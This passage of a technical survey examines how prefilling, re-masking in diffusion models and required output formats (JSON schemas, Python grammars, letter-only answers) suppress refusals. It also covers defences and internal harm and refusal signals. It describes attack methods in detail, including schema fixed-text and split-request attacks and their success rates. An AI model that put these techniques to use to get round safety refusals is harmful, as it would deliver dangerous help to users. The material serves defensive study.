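The A2D defence trains the model to refuse at any position. It blanks out a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and teaches the model to fill every blank with the end-of-text marker. With safe answers, the model learns to restore the original words. The share of blanks varies from almost none to all of them, so the model learns to refuse at every stage of writing. When it refuses, the answer stops or never starts, and the user gets no apology or explanation.

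A2D cut the success rate of the template attack to 1.3% on LLaDA and 0.0% on Dream. It also cut the success rate of ordinary prefilling from 69.6% to 1.9% on LLaDA and from 64.0% to 0.0% on Dream. When the attacker supplied all but one sentence of a harmful answer, the trained models almost never completed it.

The effect on harmless requests was mixed. The trained models answered everything in XSTest, a set of short, harmless questions that sound dangerous. On 70 long requests of a similar kind, the share answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1% for LLaDA, rose from 45.7% to 54.3% for its successor LLaDA-1.5, and barely changed for Dream.

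Success rates for the template attack vary widely between papers. For the original LLaDA on the StrongREJECT requests, Jeung and colleagues report 82.1%, while Wang and colleagues report 8.6%. The gap probably comes from differences in the judge or the details of the set-up. Figures from different papers therefore can't show which defence is better.

A2D did badly against an attack that breaks the rule that committed tokens stay fixed. In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh (2026) tampered with LLaDA's half-written answers. Erasing only the start of a refusal led to harmful answers for just 4.4% of requests, because the model nearly always wrote it again. The full attack succeeded on 76.1% of 159 requests to the original model, and on 89.9% after A2D training.

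Singh attributes the difference to the text left after the tampering. A wordy refusal can extend beyond the part the attacker changes, and because the model reads text on both sides of each blank, the remaining words steer the answer back towards refusing. A silent refusal leaves only end markers, which don't counter the attacker's changes.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covers one model and doesn't isolate the length of the refusal, because A2D training changes the model in other ways too. Training the same model to refuse at several lengths would be a fairer test. The wordy refusals didn't offer much protection either, since the original model gave harmful answers to 95.0% of requests under a more effective version of the attack.

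The attacker must be able to change the half-finished answer, as anyone running an open-weight diffusion model can. Singh also warns about Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model that can stream its intermediate text to users, although seeing the text doesn't necessarily let them change it.

A provider could detect this kind of tampering by comparing the start of the answer with the model's earlier predictions for the same positions. Singh's version of this check caught all 50 attacks in a small test, with no false alarms. A simpler check for an increase in the number of blanks caught only seven.

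## Can a required output format suppress a refusal?

An ordinary output format can block a refusal by accident, without an attacker choosing which tokens to ban. Developers often need a model to return a single letter, a row of data or a working program, none of which has an obvious place for a refusal. Software that enforces such a format can make a normal refusal impossible, and merely asking for a short, fixed answer can make refusals much rarer.

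### How constrained decoding works

The software converts whatever the developer supplies, such as a schema or a list of options, into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. At each step it masks the tokens that the grammar rules out and rescales the rest. An allowed token therefore gets the probability

q(x_t | x_<t) = p(x_t | x_<t) / Z_t

where p is the model's own probability and Z_t is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens at that step.

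Suppose a model responds to a harmful question by giving 97% to the first word of a refusal, 2% to "yes" and 1% to "no". If the format allows only "yes" and "no", Z is 0.03, and rescaling gives "yes" 67% and "no" 33%. Anyone who sees only the output can't tell that the model would almost always have refused. (Z does reveal this, so it can help to measure how far a format pushed the model.)

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) state formally in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that if the grammar accepts no refusals, the probability of a refusal is exactly zero, however likely it was without the grammar. The model may still avoid giving harmful help, for instance by choosing a wrong option or writing a program that does nothing, but it cannot make clear that it is declining.

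The software that enforces a format checks only that the output can still be completed validly, so an answer can reach the token limit before it is complete. When Dang and colleagues enforced a JSON format with a limit of 128 tokens, nearly 5% of the outputs still broke the format. A safety test shouldn't count such incomplete answers as refusals.

### Why masking changes the mix of answers

Rescaling also changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. Dang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a rule that exactly one digit must be 1. Either first digit can lead to a valid string, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. The only valid string that starts with 1 is 100, so it gets a probability of 1/2, while 010 and 001 share the other half.

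| Valid string | Probability with no rule | Probability given that the string is valid | Probability under step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The third column shows the model's probability of writing each valid string given the format, which is the string's original probability divided by 3/8, the total for all valid strings. Step-by-step masking instead divides each string's probability by the product of the Z values along its path. That product is 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for the other two. Masking therefore raises a string's probability most when the software removes the most probability along that string's path.

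Step-by-step masking could work against a refusal even when the format has room for one. For example, a format might accept either a full answer or a short code for declining, and a model might start each half the time. Without masking, the model would break off with an apology in nine of every ten answers it starts, which the format forbids. Only 9% of its valid outputs would then be full answers. With masking, 50% would be, because the software prevents the model from breaking off.

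Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove that the distortion can become severe when the model gives most of its probability, a share b, to invalid outputs. The KL divergence between the two distributions can then be at least proportional to ln(1/(1 − b)), which grows without limit as b approaches 1. They call the bias universal, but the theorem shows only that such a case exists for every b, not that every format causes it. Still, if a format does not allow refusals, b is close to 1 for requests that the model nearly always refuses.

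When Dang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write database queries, correcting the distortion raised its accuracy from about 60% under plain masking to 69% with their best method. But no correction can restore a refusal that the format excludes, because even an unbiased method returns only valid outputs. The simplest unbiased method, which discards invalid answers after the model has written them, would at least make the refusals visible. If a model refused 99% of the time, this method would discard about 99 answers for each one it kept.

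### What happens when the answer has to be a letter?

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that refusals nearly disappear under a required format, even when the model is free to break it. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For an open version, they removed the options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them. In the multiple-choice version, they instructed the model to reply with only a letter but did not use software to enforce this.

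Llama-3.1-8B answered each open-ended question ten times and refused in 10.1% of its answers. Qwen3-8B answered each one eight times and refused in 1.3%. In the multiple-choice version, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended answers. Llama chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the ones it had never refused in the open-ended version, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its refusals.

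The instruction to answer with only a letter affected refusals more than the answer options did. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly with a letter. When they showed the options without any instruction about format, the probability that the answer would open like a refusal was about 0.5. With the letter-only instruction, it fell to about 0.05. The wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt made little difference. The correct letter still tells the user which of four hazardous claims is true, although it arguably gives away less than an explanation, so a model might reasonably refuse less often.

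To find where the refusal gets lost, the researchers used a tuned lens, a tool that estimates which token the model will produce from each layer's activations.

| What the lens detected | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely, multiple choice | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal token becomes likely, open question | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

In the version requiring a letter, the letter emerged abruptly, whether or not the model refused the open version of the question. The probability of the refusal token rose gradually in the open version but stayed near zero when a letter was required. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the fast process producing the letter suppresses the slower build-up of refusal.

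The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. In Llama, the refusal token normally starts to rise at layer 11, before the letter emerges at layer 15. In the multiple-choice version it never rises, so something seems to have stopped it before the letter emerged. The researchers trained a separate lens on multiple-choice prompts, where the final answer was nearly always a letter. Such a lens may learn to predict letters whatever the activations contain, which would make the flat refusal curve less informative.

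In another measurement, which did not use the lens, the researchers computed a refusal direction from a different set of harmful prompts and measured how closely Llama's activations aligned with it at layer 11. The cosine similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that Llama mostly refused, but only about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. Plainly harmful requests reached 0.34. The difference therefore already exists at layer 11, which again suggests an earlier cause. In Qwen the pattern was weak and was based on only 67 questions.

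Finally, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the letters' scores in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. If the lost probability had spread across the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, the refusal token would have reached only about 0.012. Switching off random heads had little effect. So the letter and the refusal seem to compete, but the letter remained far more likely, and refusals didn't return in Qwen.

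For safety benchmarks, the behavioural result matters more than the mechanism. A WMDP score measures what a model knows, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they refuse open questions. Scoring programs that compare only the probabilities of the four answer letters would hide refusals completely. This is in effect constrained decoding with four allowed tokens, so a model that gave 95% of its probability to refusing could still get full marks. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results next to multiple-choice ones.

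### Attacks that use a format

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in a study first released in March 2025, tested attacks through structured output on 13 models. One attack put the harmful request and an agreeable opening into the schema as fixed text, behind a harmless prompt. The other split the request between the prompt and the schema, so that neither looked harmful alone. These are the average attack success rates over five sets of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as judge:

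| Model | Plain request | Fixed text | Fixed text, schema filter on | Split request | Split request, schema filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 99% | 8% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 98% | 8% | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 90% | 8% | 95% | 94% |

The split request also succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A filter that read the prompt and the schema together caught only about a quarter of the split requests.

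These rates don't isolate the effect of a format. Fixed text in a schema works like prefilling, and splitting a request disguises it, which might prevent a refusal even without an enforced format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't report a run with the same split request and no schema. A case study of one model, Phi-3.5-MoE, comes closer to isolating the format's effect. Requiring JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal before the researchers put any harmful text in the schema. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues left out Anthropic's models because their API didn't offer schema-based output at the time, so the omission isn't evidence that those models resist the attack. The API now offers it.

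The researchers also tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states. On 50 requests to Llama-3-8B, it cut the success rate of the fixed-text attack from 84% to 32%. When that attack was combined with a prompt jailbreak, the defence cut the rate only from 94% to 78%. A grammar can also block the token that ends an answer, so a defence that relies on stopping early cannot end the answer cleanly.

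Zhang, Lu and Li isolated the effect of the format much better in a June 2026 study. They left each request unchanged and forced the output to follow Python's ordinary grammar, which contains nothing harmful. They sent 502 requests for malicious code to ten models, running five themselves and reaching the other five through an API. An automated judge scored whether each answer was harmful and, more strictly, whether the code did what was requested.

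| Models | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, with grammar | Did what was asked, no grammar | Did what was asked, with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Through an API | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The share of harmful answers rose for all ten models. The stricter measure rose less, and for Llama-3-8B on one set of requests it fell from 34.0% to 27.0%, so some of the extra harmful answers were probably poor attempts. In a check of 100 answers, the judge agreed with human ratings on 87% for the share of harmful answers and 85% for the stricter measure, so there were too few disagreements to explain increases of this size.

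Zhang, Lu and Li's explanation that a code grammar leaves no room for a refusal holds only for refusals written as ordinary sentences, because a model can still refuse in a comment or a printed message. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini often declined by writing an empty placeholder. When the researchers changed the grammar to exclude placeholders, GPT-5's rate of harmful answers on one set rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. With no grammar, the rate was 32.1%.

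So the models also lacked training in how to decline within a program. To test this, the researchers gave three models extra training. One version taught them to prefer refusals to harmful code. The other also taught them to prefer unrelated, harmless code to harmful code, for use when a refusal isn't available. With the Python grammar enforced, the rates of harmful answers were:

| Model | No extra training | Refusals only | Refusals and harmless code |
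|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Training on refusals alone had worked much better without the grammar, cutting Llama's rate from 54.5% to 9.5%. With training on harmless code, rates stayed between 4% and 13% even when another model rewrote the grammar up to ten times to defeat the training. Like the deflection training of Rachidy and colleagues, this method gives the model a safe answer that doesn't depend on refusal words. However, the user gets valid but irrelevant code, with no sign that the model has declined.

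### Can the format include a refusal?

A developer can give the model a clearer way to refuse by adding an option or a field for declining. How well this restores refusals is uncertain, because neither attack study compared the same format with and without such a field, and the multiple-choice experiment had no option to decline.

The position of a field for declining probably matters. OpenAI states that its models fill in a schema's fields in the order the developer lists them. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, required fields come before optional ones. An optional field for declining would therefore come after any required answer, when the model may already have written the harmful part.

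OpenAI and Anthropic also let a refusal override the required format. OpenAI's API returns the refusal in a separate field, because a refusal need not follow the schema. It has done this since the feature launched, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. Anthropic's documentation states that a refusal takes precedence over the schema and that the response then gives "refusal" as its stop reason. The request still counts as successful, so a program that checks only for errors would miss the refusal. Anthropic advises developers to track refusals separately.

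The model doesn't always use this exit. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a user reports that a model apologised inside an ordinary text field and left the official refusal field empty. When the format allowed only a whole number, the model returned zero. This is one anecdote about an old version of the software, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 also seldom refused when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked them, even though the exit was available. Those attacks disguised the request or supplied the start of the answer, so they don't show how often a model uses the exit when a plain harmful request comes with an innocent schema.

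The instructions that accompany a format could also matter. Anthropic's service automatically adds a prompt explaining the required format to Claude. Epifantsev and colleagues found that an instruction to answer with only a letter was enough to suppress most refusals in Llama and Qwen. However, that instruction is much more restrictive than a typical schema, and they didn't test Claude.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose adding special refusal tokens that no user's grammar can mask, so that a model can still refuse during constrained decoding. A provider could enforce this on its own servers, where users control only the grammar. But anyone running an open-weight model also controls the masking software and could mask those tokens.

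## Does the model still register the harm after its refusal is overridden?

When a model gives harmful help after a forced opening, it may have lost the information that the request was harmful, or it may still have that information and comply anyway. In the second case, a defence could use the information to stop the answer or restore the refusal. The text of the answer doesn't show which is true, so researchers examine the model's internal activations.

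### Reading a signal and testing whether it matters

The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. For a harm probe, researchers record the activations h on harmful and harmless requests and fit weights w and a constant b, so that

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function. They often report the probe's quality as an AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

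A good probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, could easily read Llama-3.1-70B's uncertainty about the next token from its activations. Shifting the activations along that signal barely changed the uncertainty. To learn whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

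The best-known intervention on refusals uses the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. This direction, r, is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, scaled to length 1. Adding a positive multiple of r to an activation x can make the model refuse harmless requests. Replacing x with x − (x · r)r, which removes the direction, can stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

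A single direction now seems too simple to explain refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of requests that lack necessary details. Two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. Yet pushing the model along any of them made it refuse more harmful and harmless requests, in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model worded its refusal.

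### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model can register that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the control tokens, which the chat template puts between the request and the answer. Activations at the last request token clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the control tokens clustered by whether the model refused. Leaving out the control tokens cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the drops were smaller for Llama 2 and Qwen2. In a task designed to separate the two signals, steering along the harm direction had the opposite effect from steering along the refusal direction.

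Safety tuning seems to strengthen mainly refusal, rather than the model's ability to recognize harm. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 untuned models with their tuned versions. Probes could already detect harm in the untuned models, and tuning didn't make it systematically easier to detect. But in all 18 pairs, the tuned model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, pushed more strongly towards refusal words on harmful requests. The median share of this push that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

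Weng and colleagues found that in six reasoning models, harm could be read from the activations throughout the chain of thought, but the activations only weakly favoured refusal words until just before the answer began. This can be consistent with the evidence that reasoning models often settle whether to refuse much earlier, because an activation should favour refusal words most strongly just before the model writes one, regardless of when it made the decision.

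### What prefilling leaves intact

In the most detailed study of these signals under prefilling, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), Kwon trained a harm probe on activations at the last token of the prompt in four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters). Prefilling a short, agreeable opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The requests it now complied with had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for requests it refused without the opening and 0.055 for harmless ones. The harmful requests that the other three models complied with after prefilling scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

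Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, as Kwon acknowledges. A model computes its activations for the prompt from the prompt alone, so text added afterwards can't change them. The "refused" group also consists of harmful requests sent without the opening, and the model complies with nearly all of them once the opening is added, so the two scores were bound to be close. The useful finding is that the model complied even though the harm signal was already strong.

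When the opening was weaker, the strength of the harm signal had some influence on whether the model refused. With a noncommittal opening, the 1.5B model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and its harm score predicted which ones, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer.

The probe had also partly learned the style of its training requests. On a different set, its average score was only 0.49 for harmful requests, compared with 0.21 for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Prefilling doesn't affect a monitor that reads the prompt, but the monitor can still misclassify the prompt. Kwon points out that ordinary input filters already have this advantage over prefilling.

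### Bringing the refusal back

If the harm signal is still there, adding it where the model writes its answer might restore the refusal. Kwon tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding either the probe's harm direction or the model's own "refuse-state". The refuse-state is the model's average activations early in an answer without prefilling, minus those with prefilling. The first test covered the forced opening and the next 18 tokens.

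| Added to the activations | Where | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 3% |
| Harm direction | Whole answer | 41% |
| Harm direction | First half | 42% |
| Harm direction, double strength | Second half | 6% |
| Harm direction | A single token at the start | 9% |
| Refuse-state | Whole answer | 78% |
| Refuse-state | First half | 74% |
| Refuse-state | A single token at the start | 13% |
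| Random direction, same size as refuse-state | First half | 0% |

The random control matters because any large disturbance might stop the model from continuing the forced opening. In an earlier version of the experiment, replacing the activations at the start of the answer with typical ones from harmful requests restored every refusal, but so did using typical ones from *harmless* requests. The harm direction passed a stricter test less clearly than the refuse-state did. In a separate run, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions, but the best random direction restored 60%.

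The refuse-state result is stronger. Kwon computed the state from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others, and the same procedure restored 69% of refusals in Phi-3-mini, compared with 2% for a random direction. On harmless requests, adding the state raised refusals only from 12% to 18%, so it does not simply make the model write refusal words, even though it comes from moments when the model was writing a refusal. Its effect depends on the request, as one would expect if it combines with a harm signal that survives the attack.

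The position results are less certain. The "first half" is only about eleven tokens, including the forced ones. An addition in the second half left little room for a refusal phrase before the text ended, which may partly explain its weaker effect. Tests with longer answers would show whether a late correction works and whether the restored refusals last. The effect of the harm direction also depended on changing the activations at the forced tokens. When Kwon added it only to the tokens the model generated, at most 3% of refusals returned.

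### Suppressed safety or ordinary continuation?

A forced opening could work by suppressing a safety mechanism, or the model could just be continuing the text it was given. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon stopped the first few generated tokens from attending to the forced opening, which blocks one way the opening can influence later text. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt.

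| Model | Harmful content, no block | Opening blocked | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untuned | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 16% | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The untuned models have no safety tuning to suppress, yet they depend on the opening in the same way. Ordinary continuation is therefore enough to explain most of the opening's effect, though active suppression could still account for a small part. Tuning does affect which words become more likely when the opening's influence weakens. Of the probability that the compliant continuation lost because of the block, 24% went to refusal words in the tuned 1.5B model and only 3% in the untuned one.

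Blocking the opening did not reliably bring refusals back, either. In the tuned 1.5B model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, less than harmful content fell, so some answers became neither harmful nor a refusal. The tuned 7B model resisted the opening better, refusing 24% of requests despite it, but that figure fell to 20% when the opening was blocked. Kwon detected refusals by matching phrases, and the separate check for harmful content makes these results easier to trust.

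### Does the refusal signal fade first?

Kwon's probe is applied to the prompt, before any forced tokens. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked the refusal and harm signals through the forced text and into the model's own continuation. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in the middle of the network affects the words the model later produces. They defined the refusal signal with a list of words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harm signal with a list of words such as "illegal" and "dangerous".

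The harm and refusal signals both weakened as forced tokens accumulated, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the forced text, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen for harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level. Once the model began generating its own tokens, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

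The harm signal in these curves may reflect the subject of the forced text rather than a lasting judgement about the request, since a forced passage of harmful instructions could keep words like "dangerous" active. Kwon found a related problem when measuring the harm direction at the start of the answer. An innocuous forced opening lowered the reading even more than the attack did, so the reading depended heavily on the words at that position.

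The J-Anchor defence uses the signals from before the attack to repair the later ones:

1. At the token that marks the start of the model's turn, the software measures both signals and expresses them as z, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless requests.
2. If the stronger signal, averaged over three layers, exceeds 0.75, the defence switches on.
3. It sets a target for each refusal direction, z* = ρ · max(z_refusal, z_harm), where ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model.
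4. At every forced token, it raises any refusal signal that is below its target. While the model writes, it does so only if the signal has also dropped below its level before the attack.

The harm signal can therefore set the target even when the refusal signal was weak. On 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Short opening, no defence | Short opening, J-Anchor | 500 forced tokens, no defence | 500 forced tokens, J-Anchor | 500 forced tokens, random directions |
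|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% | 53.0% |

The last column shows the results of applying the same kind of correction along random directions. This worked far less well in three models, which is good evidence that the refusal signal affects the outcome. It worked almost perfectly in Gemma, so Gemma's result provides little evidence about refusal. The judge recorded only whether an answer was harmful, so it would have counted broken text as a successful defence.

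J-Anchor's measured side effects were modest. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 5.3 percentage points on two benchmarks, and scores on two sets of 100 maths problems changed by three points or less. A second judge found a larger rise in Gemma's refusals on one benchmark, from 3.0% to 11.7%. Whether J-Anchor refused fewer harmless requests than a version of Any-Depth Alignment, a rival defence, on Gemma and Qwen3.5 also depended on the judge. Yang and colleagues sent the harmless requests without prefilling, so the effect on legitimate uses of prefilling is unknown.

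### Can a model report that someone else started its answer?

A simpler defence would be to ask the model whether it meant its answer. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, using ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and 1,085 harmful requests. Each model answered once normally and once after a forced opening. They then asked "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" and classified the reply as claiming or disowning the answer.

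Where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled answers as intended. That figure needs a baseline, because a model that disowned everything would score 0%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore report a recognition gap:

Δ = P(claim | normal answer) − P(claim | prefilled answer)

The best model, Qwen3-14B, claimed about 87% of its normal answers as its own and 12.7% of the prefilled ones, a gap of 74.1 percentage points. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

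A model can disown a harmful answer without detecting that someone tampered with it. When the forced opening was harmless and unrelated to the request, the gap for the Qwen models nearly disappeared, which suggests that they had been reacting to harmful content. The Gemma models still showed a gap with harmless openings. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with their response, the three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, whether or not it had been prefilled.

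The recognition gap also seems to depend on the refusal direction. Removing that direction from six models brought their gaps close to zero. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in four of them, and in Qwen3-14B it did so about as much as removing the refusal direction. The effect is therefore clearly specific to the refusal direction in only some models. In Gemma-3-27B, for instance, the gap was 17.6 points after removing random directions and 2.4 after removing the refusal direction.

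Training models to answer the first question correctly widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most models more vulnerable to prefilling, in one case by 28.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening outputs with an independent filter.

There is better evidence, from harmless topics, that a model can detect the forcing itself. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to pick a food and forced it to start writing about haggis. When they had it report whether its answer had been prefilled, it correctly reported a prefill. When they replaced its stored information about the prompt with that from a prompt asking for haggis, it reported no prefill. The swap had the same effect in all five subject areas they tested this way, which shows that the model used its stored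 information about the prompt to judge whether the answer was its own.

Stronger models can also recognize text that was forced on them, but not reliably. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) forced models to argue against their usual preferences on trivial questions, such as which kind of video game is better. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the forced passages, depending on how the researchers inserted them, and never flagged its own text. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the passage as foreign. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, models asked only to continue almost never mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier answer.

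## How is the cost of forcing a different token measured?

Prefilling, token masking and format rules can all make a model comply, but an attack success rate doesn't measure how far they had to move the output from what the model would normally produce. A model that complies when its most likely token is blocked is less robust than one that complies only when forced to output a token it would otherwise produce once in a million tries. Researchers have proposed several measures of that distance, which are easy to confuse because most of them start from the same next-token probabilities.

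### One step, measured six ways

In an invented example, a safety-tuned model has received a harmful request and is about to generate the first token of its answer. It assigns a probability of 0.90 to "I" (the start of a typical refusal), 0.06 to "Sorry" and 0.001 to "Sure". All other tokens share the remaining 0.039.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | How unlikely was the forced token? | "Sure": 9.97 bits |
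| Injected surprisal | How much less likely was it than the preferred token? | "Sure": 9.81 bits; "Sorry": 3.91 bits |
| Token rank | Where did it stand among the model's choices? | "Sorry": 2nd; "Sure": between 3rd and 41st |
| Logit gap | How far is refusing ahead of complying? | 6.80 logits |
| Expected number of samples (1/p) | How many ordinary tries would produce this token by chance? | "Sure": 1,000 |
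| Negative logarithm of the allowed mass | How much of the model's probability does a format forbid? | 4.04 bits if only "Sorry" and "Sure" are allowed |

Injected surprisal is the forced token's surprisal minus the 0.15 bits for "I", the token the model would otherwise have produced. It therefore depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which here gives log₂(0.90/0.001) = 9.81 bits. Masking "I" under greedy decoding produces "Sorry", with an injected surprisal of 3.91 bits, and the model probably goes on to refuse. Injected surprisal therefore measures the size of the forced change, but not whether it moves the model towards compliance.

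A token's rank doesn't show how much less likely it is than the top token. Forcing the second-ranked token has a cost of 3.91 bits here, but the cost would be only 0.74 bits if the top two tokens had probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30. The example also doesn't determine the rank of "Sure", because up to 38 of the unnamed tokens could each be slightly more likely.

The sign of the logit gap shows whether refusal or compliance is more likely. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap between "I" and "Sure" is ln(900), or 6.80. This is the injected surprisal of "Sure" in different units, but only because the model's most probable token is a refusal token. If "Sure" were more probable than "I", the gap would be negative, whereas injected surprisal can't fall below zero.

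The expected number of samples is an average, and the chance of seeing "Sure" at least once in 1,000 tries is 63%. This average also assumes sampling from the full distribution, but many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.95, only "I" and "Sorry" would remain, so "Sure" would never appear.

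The last measure describes the format and is the same whichever token comes out. If a format allows only "Sorry" and "Sure", which together have a probability of 0.061, the measure is 4.04 bits. Within that format, "Sure" has a 1.6% chance, which adds 5.93 bits. Together these make the full 9.97 bits, so this measure can separate the format's effect from the effect of chance afterwards.

### Decoding-Level Taboo

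Kamijo and colleagues introduced injected surprisal in August 2026 to measure the severity of a stress test, Decoding-Level Taboo. At the start of each new word, the test masks the top i tokens (i is 1, 2, 4 or 8) and so forces the next one down. The cost of each intervention is

ΔS_t = −log₂ P(forced token | x_<t) + log₂ P(preferred token | x_<t)

Both probabilities come from the unmodified model, but x_<t includes the words already forced. The formula therefore measures the extra push at this step, given where the earlier pushes have led. Over an answer of T tokens, the total and the mean are

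S_total = Σ ΔS_t, summed from t = 1 to T

S_mean = S_total / number of interventions

Steps without an intervention add nothing to the total. The total grows with the length of the answer, and masking makes answers longer, by about 1.4 times on maths problems even at i = 1, so the mean is better for comparing models.

The researchers tested untuned and chat-tuned versions of four model families on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They took the problems that each model normally solves and measured how many it still solved under masking:

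| Model | Untuned, top token masked | Tuned, top token masked | Tuned, top eight masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

With the top eight tokens masked, every untuned model in the table kept less than 8%. Larger models generally kept more. Among tuned Qwen2.5 models with the top token masked, the share rose from 6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 93% at 32 billion, then fell to 85% at 72 billion. The untuned 32-billion-parameter model kept 59% at the mildest setting. With eight tokens masked, it kept only 13%, while its tuned version kept 74%.

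The tuned Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models did better than their untuned versions, even though masking injected more bits into them at every rank. This difference in bits probably arises because tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and a comparison by rank alone would have missed it. The ranges of injected bits for tuned and untuned models overlap only partly, so the study doesn't compare them at strictly equal amounts.

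Tuning made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which often fell into loops or never reached a final answer. It helped the 70B version, which kept 75% of its normal accuracy with the top token masked, compared with 36% for the untuned one. Yet the penalty for masking, in bits, was slightly smaller for the tuned 70B model than for the untuned one, so a more concentrated distribution can't be the general reason tuned models recover.

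Recovery also depends on whether another word can replace the masked one. On a test of Python programming, nearly every program failed under masking because required keywords have no synonyms.

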